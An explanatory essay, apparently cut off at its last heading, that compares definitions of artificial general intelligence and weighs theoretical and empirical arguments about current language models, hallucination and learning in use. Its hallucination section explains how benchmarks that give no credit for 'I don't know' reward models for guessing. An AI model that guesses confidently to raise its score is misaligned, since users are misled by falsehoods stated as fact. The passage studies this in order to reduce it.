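# How far current AI systems are from artificial general intelligence, and how to judge claims that they are human-like

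## What "general" and "human-like" mean, and how today's AI systems are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with the breadth and competence of human intelligence. The term distinguishes such systems from programs that do only one kind of thing, such as play chess, however well they do it. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that could be used in any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel for the title of a book. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, recounts this history and adds that people now often use the term loosely for any very capable system.

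In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia both said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here. The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test. Whether they are right depends on what such a system can do and which of several definitions one applies. Some of the definitions depend on how the systems work, so this section begins with how they are built.

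### How a current system is made

Nearly all leading AI systems are built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and together the weights determine the network's output for a given input. The weights are set by a training algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The usual design is the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for the next piece of output.

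Training begins with pre-training. Developers collect text, images and recordings, filter them, and break the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model's basic task is to predict the next token of a passage. No one has to label the right answer, because the passage already contains it. The task is harder than it sounds, because predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook, for example, requires some knowledge of chemistry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by over 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

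OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, though the recordings were used partly in the form of transcripts and captions. OpenAI generated some of the material with its own earlier models. It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work, so the model's skill at office work is weaker evidence of generality than skill at tasks it wasn't trained for.

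Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The rule a system uses to choose its next action is called its policy. Here the policy is the language model itself, and each action is a token. Sometimes the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one (or runs the code against tests), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

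Because training may check only the final answer, the model can reach it by any method. Models trained this way write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they learn in training to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the reasoning step answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Progress from this technique has been clearest in fields where each step can be checked. It is less clear how much it helps with a eulogy or a hiring decision, where no program can mark the result.

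A model's weights stop changing when it is released. It is then a fixed model, which uses the same weights to produce every answer, regardless of who is asking or what they asked before. The context can vary, meaning the text and other input that the model can read while producing an answer. A model given a few examples of an unfamiliar notation will often apply the notation correctly to the next case. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the examples stay in the context. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and argue that robust behaviour requires new knowledge and skills that persist.

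A model's weights are fixed only between updates. Developers fine-tune released models again, and some data from their use goes into later training. OpenAI reports that it used interactions with its products as training data for GPT-6 Astra, and says it may use conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Experience can therefore change the weights when the company uses it in a later round of training, but this is slower and less direct than learning from work while doing it.

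People rarely deal with a bare model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat window and adds web access and content filters. The software around a model that feeds it input, stores its notes and runs its actions is the harness (some authors write "scaffolding"). With a suitable harness a model becomes an agent, set to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The cycle is simple enough:

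1. The harness places the task, the instructions and a list of tools in the context.
2. The model writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to open a page or run a command.
3. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again.

This goes on until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit. A context has a finite length, so on long jobs the harness may summarise earlier steps or keep notes in a file for the model to reread.

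People use the word "agent" more loosely than this. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition and noted that the word may refer to a system that merely calls tools, one that pursues a goal over many steps, or one that adapts over time. OpenAI defines agents by their ability to accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic defines them by the model's control over its process and tools. Neither definition requires an agent to improve with practice.

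The harness also makes it harder to tell what a test has measured. In ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scores 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since that is what people will use, but they admit that this is rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A question about a historical event no longer tests memory once the system can search the web. At a minimum, they suggest giving the human comparison group the same tools.

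### Four ways of defining AGI

The best-known definition is economic. In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems must work without much supervision and do better than people, not just equal them, at most work that has a price. This definition is attractive because economic value offers something to measure. In *Position* (2023), the Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues object that some abilities people count as intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. They also object that a system may be able to do a job long before law or custom lets it, while an economic definition seems to require that the system be deployed. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts or which humans the systems must outperform.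 According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), principles that OpenAI's chief executive published in 2026 emphasize AGI less than the 2018 charter did.

A cognitive definition leaves the labour market out and looks at abilities of mind. For Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, an AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They make this precise with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. From it they take ten components, among them reasoning, working memory, the long-term storage of new information, and speed. Each carries 10% of a total score, and only 100% signifies AGI. A system with nine perfect components and nothing in the tenth would therefore score 90% and fail. Motor skill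 and touch do not count. Nor does specialist know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues are explicit that they are after human-level and not "economy-level" AI. (GPT-5 scored 57%.)

Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, though not the same ten, and would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They set no single pass mark, and would want further scrutiny even if a system beat the median person or reached the 99th percentile on every faculty.

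ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle-game test, defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". On this view, having many skills proves little, because a developer can train a system on each of them. What counts is how much experience the system needs to learn a new one. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes in a game it has never seen, which is a fair measure of experience within the game. Efficiency could also be measured in computation, money or energy, and a system could do well on one measure and badly on another. People could also disagree about whether pre-training counts as experience. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first. Current models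 are very slow learners if the trillions of tokens used in pre-training count, but the comparison with humans looks quite different if pre-training is treated as the machine's equivalent of evolution and schooling and only later learning is counted.

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a grid that rates a system's performance in levels and its generality as either "narrow" or "general". A general system is placed at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including tasks such as learning a new skill. Above the first level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so English writing is measured against that of fluent, literate adults.

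| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
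| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

The grid also has a level 0, for ordinary software such as a calculator. Its weakness is that it measures breadth too coarsely. It has six levels of performance but only two of generality, so a system that handles half of all cognitive tasks well has no natural place in it.

### Why one system can get several verdicts

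Assessments of the chatbots of 2023 differed widely, and could have done so even if the assessors had agreed on every fact about what the models did. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that such models were already AGI because they could take on an open-ended range of tasks. Morris and colleagues classified them as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level above ordinary software, because they considered generality without reliable performance insufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4, also from 2023, a score of 27%.

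Part of the difference between definitions comes from which humans they compare AI with. Morris and colleagues judge that OpenAI's economic definition best matches their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile, whereas several older definitions, including Legg's, fit "Competent", the 50th. The rest comes from what each definition leaves out. A system that did most paid work better than the people now paid for it, but retained nothing from one job to the next, would satisfy the wording of OpenAI's charter but get no credit for long-term memory storage from Hendrycks and colleagues. A system as competent at everything as an ordinary educated adult, but with no outstanding skills, would score 100% under their definition yet outperform few professionals in their own fields.

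Real systems make this worse because they have what researchers call a jagged profile, with very high ability on some tasks and weakness on others that people find easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses evidence from before December 2025, lists counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long jobs among the weak spots. Such lists go out of date quickly. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing about a later model from Anthropic, defines AGI as parity with most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It concludes that the model is "almost" AGI by that definition, and that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

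### Human-level and human-like

All four definitions concern human-level performance, meaning results as good as people's on a stated range of tasks, by whatever means. None requires a machine to resemble a person. Morris and colleagues state this as a principle ("capabilities, not processes"), and Burnell and colleagues also look at what a system accomplishes and stay neutral about how.

"Human-like" can mean resembling people in outward behaviour or in the process behind it. The classic test of behaviour is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine passes if its conversation resembles a person's closely enough to mislead that judge. Morris and colleagues think that in practice the game mostly shows how easy people are to fool. A machine can also far exceed human ability without being human-like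 in any respect, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic.

Claims about process are harder to establish, and some differences are already clear. People read by seeing or touching letters, while a language model receives tokens directly. Burnell and colleagues link this to the trouble models have had with spelling. Language may also play a different role. People who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas, in Musser's article, sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in the models. A model's written chain of thought reads much like a person thinking aloud, but that similarity is in the text, which is behaviour rather than process.

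The process behind a result matters even to someone who cares only about results. When a person does well on a reasoning test, an employer can guess a good deal about their other abilities, because reasoning and other abilities tend to go together in people. That may not be true of a machine. The same test may then lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is named after, and related abilities need separate tests.

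### Kinds of evidence

Claims about what AI systems can do rest on several kinds of evidence. A theoretical argument derives a limit or a possibility from premises about how a system works, without running it. In an experiment, researchers set the conditions, vary something and measure what follows, so that they can trace a difference to its cause. An observation of use records what systems do in ordinary work, where nobody controls the tasks or the amount of human help. A single case, such as a proof, shows that something happened once, but not how often it would happen again. A survey collects people's judgements, which are only as reliable as their grounds for making them.

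## Theoretical arguments about what current systems cannot do

Some researchers argue that it is mathematically impossible to reach AGI by current methods, or at least to build a language model that people can rely on. The mathematics is usually correct, and most of the disagreement is about whether the premises describe real systems and problems.

### No learner is best at everything

Suppose a learner sees the yes-or-no labels of nine objects and must guess the label of a tenth. If every possible labelling of the ten is equally likely, the tenth label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", whatever the first nine are. No method can then beat a coin toss on average, and a method that does well on some labellings must do badly on others. This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready: averaged over all possible problems, no learning method is better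 than any other.

The argument against AGI adds the premise that a general intelligence would have to do well on every problem, and concludes that no such intelligence can exist. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, use the theorem this way in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They also argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks to learn can devote almost none of its energy to each, so a specialist will outperform it.

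The theorem holds only if all problems count equally, and nearly all possible problems have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) argues that patternless problems are extremely uncommon in practice, that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to that structure. Shared structure also weakens the resource argument, because a system can use what it learns from one task on related tasks.

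Legg and Hutter (2007) had already proposed a definition of intelligence, in *Universal Intelligence*, that gives problems unequal weight. They score a policy π by how well it does across environments, where an environment is anything that answers actions with observations and rewards, such as a game:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy π can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated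 formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it is excellent in one complicated environment and useless elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter point out that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, because the measure weights environments unequally. But the weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. No one can compute the score exactly, either, because no program can find K in general.

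Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially well, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing what the senses deliver. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is not good at chess compared with ordinary chess software, and that people think he is only because they compare him with other people. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

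Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that people are not general in the unlimited sense, but that makes the theorem less of an obstacle to AGI. If people are not general in that sense, a machine can have the breadth and competence of human intelligence without being so either. Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general" and to copying humans as a goal, but they propose aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do.

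### Errors that compound

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the context for the next. LeCun argued in 2023 that this makes long answers drift away from the right one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the formula that usually goes with his argument. With its premises written out, the argument is:

1. At each step the model makes an error with some fixed probability e, whatever happened at earlier steps.
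2. A single error anywhere makes the answer wrong.
3. An answer of n steps is therefore right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

A system that is 99% accurate at each step has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. If it catches and repairs nine in ten errors before they do any damage, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of success rises to 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰).

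| Errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a model can correct some of its errors, its chance of answering correctly falls later but still falls, so LeCun's conclusion still holds for long enough answers unless error correction keeps improving. But the length at which an answer becomes almost certain to be wrong depends almost entirely on the second premise, that errors are permanent.

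Many replies attack the first premise instead, because real errors are not independent. This can help or hurt. If all the errors in a hundred runs fell in the same run, the other 99 would be flawless. On the other hand, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors in repetitive prediction tasks accumulate faster than independence would predict. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of how that could happen, in which earlier errors left in the context make later ones more likely. If the error rate starts at 1% and each expected earlier error adds one percentage point, the rate reaches about 2.7% by the hundredth step. (These figures are only an illustration, since the paper doesn't fit its model to data.)

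The error rate also varies with the task. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes mistakes in tasks such as long arithmetic to attention too imprecise to pick out the right token among many similar ones. Its formula matched the measured error rates in several cases, including some where the model had been given the correct algorithm. A model that is unreliable at copying long strings of digits may therefore be much more reliable at another task of the same length.

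*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states the second premise in a strong form, that the model itself cannot roll back an early error. The model cannot change tokens it has already written, but it can still correct its answer by writing that the last line was wrong and continuing from a corrected one. Reasoning models learn to do this in training, and an agent that runs its code gets an error message when the code fails. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a sequence. It also notes that when a model tries the same problem several times, the most common answer tends to be more accurate than a single attempt, which would be odd if every attempt went wrong in the same way.

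Models' ability to correct their errors is also limited. Repeated attempts help with slips, which vary between attempts, but not with gaps in knowledge, which stay the same. A model that checks its own work may miss an error because of the same misconception that caused it, or may change a step that was right. Sometimes an early error also leads to more errors. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they wrote out the whole number, but did better when the earlier digits were correct. The last digit of a sum or product doesn't depend on the answer's other digits, so mistakes in those shouldn't have mattered. The paper suggests that a model may in some sense register that its output is wrong and then continue with more errors.

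The important question is how often errors go unrepaired in a given kind of work. Answering it requires measuring how systems perform on long tasks, because the fact that a model writes one token at a time doesn't settle it.

### Learning human behaviour from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to reach a more sweeping conclusion. They claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that it may be possible in principle, but the computing resources needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the AI must handle that nobody could ever supply them.

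In the thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The task is to find a program below a given size whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance. If there are a hundred possible behaviours in a situation and people might do two of them, chance is 2%. The program has to beat that by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. The method doesn't have to work every time.

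The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into the engineer's problem. In the hard problem, one receives strings of bits with yes-or-no labels, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable. Now suppose a fast method for the engineer's task existed. One could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the program it produced on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. The hard problem would then be easy, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so there is no such method. (Like most results of this kind, this relies on the widely believed but unproved assumption that so-called NP-hard problems have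 no fast solution.)

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. This last claim is weak because it would let them dismiss any successful test.

Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is not about human behaviour. In the informal version, the engineer's examples come from people, but the formal version allows any source that a computer can sample quickly, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn quickly from every such source, which computer scientists already knew. To reach the conclusion about AGI, one would have to show that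 human behaviour is among the sources that no method can learn from quickly.

Guerzhoy supports this by showing that the proof still works if human behaviour is replaced with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers. Yet neural networks did learn to classify those photographs. The same kind of substitution would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess. A learning method whose built-in assumptions fit that structure may succeed where a blind search would not.

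Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be saved by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so that their behaviour includes the hard cases. People have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the examples include the written steps, learning may become much easier.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem must be even harder than the engineer's, because real data are messy. But while they made the engineer's problem easier in some ways, they also allowed arbitrary sources, which may have made it much harder. Its difficulty is therefore not a minimum for the real problem. This seems to me the decisive objection, and it resembles the reply to the no-free-lunch argument, that we can infer little about structured problems from a result about arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Human behaviour may turn out to be intractable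 to learn, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply more directly to human-like behaviour than to human-level results. The engineer's program succeeds when it does something a person might do, so a chess program that finds moves no person would consider would fail even if it won every game.

### Why language models state falsehoods

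Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains such plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, by relating them to the simpler task of deciding whether a statement is valid.

Take a base model, before any post-training, and suppose that its training data contain no errors. Mix valid statements from the data with an equal number of random false ones, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also produce many falsehoods:

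error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones. For birthdays it is tiny, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements it rates above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Pre-training tends to reduce δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

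Birthdays have no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. The bound applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text closely enough, including models that are not transformers or do not predict one word at a time.

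Kalai and colleagues reject the claim, sometimes based on results like this, that language models will always hallucinate. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated in the sense above, so δ is large and the bound does not rule it out. Post-training can move a model in that direction because the model no longer has to match the distribution of its training text.

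Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers score models. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then lose a point on average, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

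Abstaining can make a system less useful. The database with a calculator gives no false answers but can't answer most questions, and Kalai and colleagues cite other theorems on the trade-off between avoiding invalid statements and producing the full range of valid ones. A useful system has to determine when it has enough information to answer. Searching the web helps with missing facts, but a system rewarded for guessing will still guess when the search fails.

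The definition of hallucination also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a true statement that is not in Wikipedia. Limiting hallucination in this sense partly means limiting originality, so avoiding all such hallucination would be a strange goal for a system meant to make discoveries.

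### What a theorem can show

A theorem can establish a limit on a stated class of systems under stated assumptions. Anyone who applies it to a system such as GPT-6 Astra has to show that the whole system, including its post-training, tools and harness, belongs to that class. If the system does what the theorem seemed to rule out, the mathematics may still be correct, but at least one assumption does not hold for that system. Failure alone does not show that the theorem is the reason, since a better model of the same kind might succeed.

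## How a system that learns in use differs from a fixed model

A language model's weights stop changing at release, while a person keeps learning on the job. Some researchers think this is the main difference between current AI and AGI, and others think it hardly matters. Most of the terms used to discuss it come from reinforcement learning.

### One round of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in steps. At each step it is in a state, which is the part of the situation relevant to its choice. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number, often zero) and arrives in a new state. In chess, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win. The system's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training aims for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, which can mean giving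 up a small reward now for a larger one later.

For a language model, where each action is a token, the state is the text in its context, and the policy's probabilities depend on the weights, written θ. On a mathematics problem, one round of a common method goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
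2. A program checks the final answers. Suppose two are right and get a reward of 1, while six are wrong and get 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each. The right attempts now count +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, making the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

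In symbols, the change in the weights is proportional to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π_θ(attempt i)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average, and the last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method is also crude about credit. Every token in a right answer gets the same push, including the tokens of a detour that didn't help, whereas a person who solves a problem can often tell which step did it.

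Developers repeat this over a great many problems, and for most models they stop before release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. (Transformer is a news site about AI, not the network design of the same name.)

### Where the learning goes

A system that learns in use follows some rule of this form after each experience:

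(θₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁) = U(θₜ, mₜ, eₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights and mₜ for everything else the system stores, such as its current context or notes in a file. The experience eₜ is what the system observed, what it did, and what reward or other feedback followed. U is the rule that turns experience into changes, which may be reinforcement learning or something as simple as saving a fact. In a fixed model θ never changes, so anything the system learns has to go into m. If the harness also clears m after each session, every session starts from the same point.

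A model learns most quickly from its context. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with a model, passage by passage. Its first suggestions were bad, but it started making good ones after he rewrote a few paragraphs and showed it the results. This improvement was lost when the session ended. Long contexts also require more computation, and models can overlook relevant material in them. When the harness summarises earlier steps to save space, details get lost. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

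External memory lasts longer. The harness saves notes, facts or pieces of working code outside the model and puts the relevant ones back into the context later. People can inspect, correct or delete single entries, and the weights don't change. The difficulty is finding the right entry at the right time. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), an old entry can become useless because the search ranks it too low, and a growing store fills up with outdated and contradictory entries that can make the system's work worse. The paper proposes judging memory by whether it improves what the agent does next, since an agent may recall an earlier failure perfectly and still repeat it. It also describes an outer loop in which results change how the system manages its memory, such as what it records, which means that U itself changes in the notation above.

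Learning in the weights requires no search, and what the system learns may carry over to cases that differ from the original experience. But each update takes more computation, and nobody can easily find, correct or remove what the system learned. A mistaken lesson may become part of how the system behaves. Developers can limit this risk by freezing the main network and training a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would be a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

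Some designs put a fast-learning part inside the model. In Google's Titans, a small memory module changes its own weights during use whenever the input is surprising, while the core network stays frozen. This loosely resembles the human brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes more slowly. But Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that when several learning systems run side by side, it is hard to know which one made a mistake.

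### Two choices over 1,000 rounds

A small example shows the possible benefits and the drawbacks of learning in use. A system chooses between A and B 1,000 times. B's average reward is always 0.5. A's average reward is 0.8 for the first 500 rounds and 0.3 afterwards, and nobody tells the system about the change. A and B could be two suppliers, one of which gets worse without warning.

A fixed policy of always choosing A earns 500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.3 = 550. Compare a learner that tries the option it thinks is worse 10% of the time and needs 50 rounds to adjust after the change:

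- In rounds 1 to 500 it earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 per round, or 385.
- In rounds 501 to 550 it still favours A and earns 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32 per round, or 16.
- In rounds 551 to 1,000 it favours B and earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48 per round, or 216.

That makes 617. If A never gets worse, the learner does worse than the fixed policy because it keeps trying B for nothing.

| Policy | A gets worse after round 500 | A never changes |
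|---|---|---|
| Always A | 550 | 800 |
| Learner | 617 | 770 |
| Always A, but a developer switches it to B 100 rounds after any drop | 630 | 800 |

The learner loses its advantage if the change comes after about round 819, because too few rounds are left to make up for what it loses by trying B. A fixed policy can also beat the learner if somebody maintains it. The one in the last row of the table does so as long as the developer makes the switch within about 165 rounds of the change. A company that updates its model often enough can therefore get much of the benefit of learning in use, provided that it notices the change and knows how to respond.

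A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. If its context includes its recent rewards, it could follow the rule "choose A, but if its recent average falls below 0.5, choose B". If it takes the same 50 rounds to detect the drop, it earns 640. But the rule works only because its writer knew B's reward, and a system following it would never detect a recovery in A.

### What can go wrong

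A neural network uses the same weights for many abilities. Training it on new material changes those weights to reduce errors on that material, without accounting for the effect on older abilities. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of those older abilities. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments on this problem. In one, language models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension during further training, and the larger models in that range lost more. In another, some of the apparent loss was recoverable because the models still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task.

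Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new. Hou and colleagues report that a small share of the original data and a suitable schedule for the size of the updates let models of 405 million and 10 billion weights learn new text with almost no loss on the old. Transformer's statement that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned is therefore too strong. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts also tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples from elsewhere, which pull the model further from its existing behaviour.

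A network can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that standard networks, trained on a long succession of tasks, gradually got worse at learning new ones until they did no better than a shallow network. They remedied this by repeatedly resetting a few of the least-used units to random values. Keeping a network able to learn can conflict with preventing it from forgetting, since a system that never updates its weights keeps its old abilities but can't learn new ones. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that rehearsing all past experience, or keeping a separate model for each task, preserves old abilities but takes ever more computation or storage.

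The loss from exploration is only 0.03 per round in the two-choice example while A is better. It would be much larger for a system that prescribes drugs, where trying the option that looks worse could harm a patient. Researchers can reset a game after a bad move, but they can't undo the effects of a bad choice in real use. Yet a system that never explores may never correct a wrong estimate, because its choices determine what evidence it gets.

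Finally, the reward signal may be wrong. Suppose that after round 500 A's true reward is 0.3, but the learner's signal reads 0.6. The learner keeps favouring A and collects a total of 545, slightly less than the policy that never learned. User feedback has the same weakness. Keeping a chatbot's weights fixed prevents two problems that could arise if every conversation changed them. Malicious users could teach it to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users might make it forget its earlier training.

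### Is this the missing ability?

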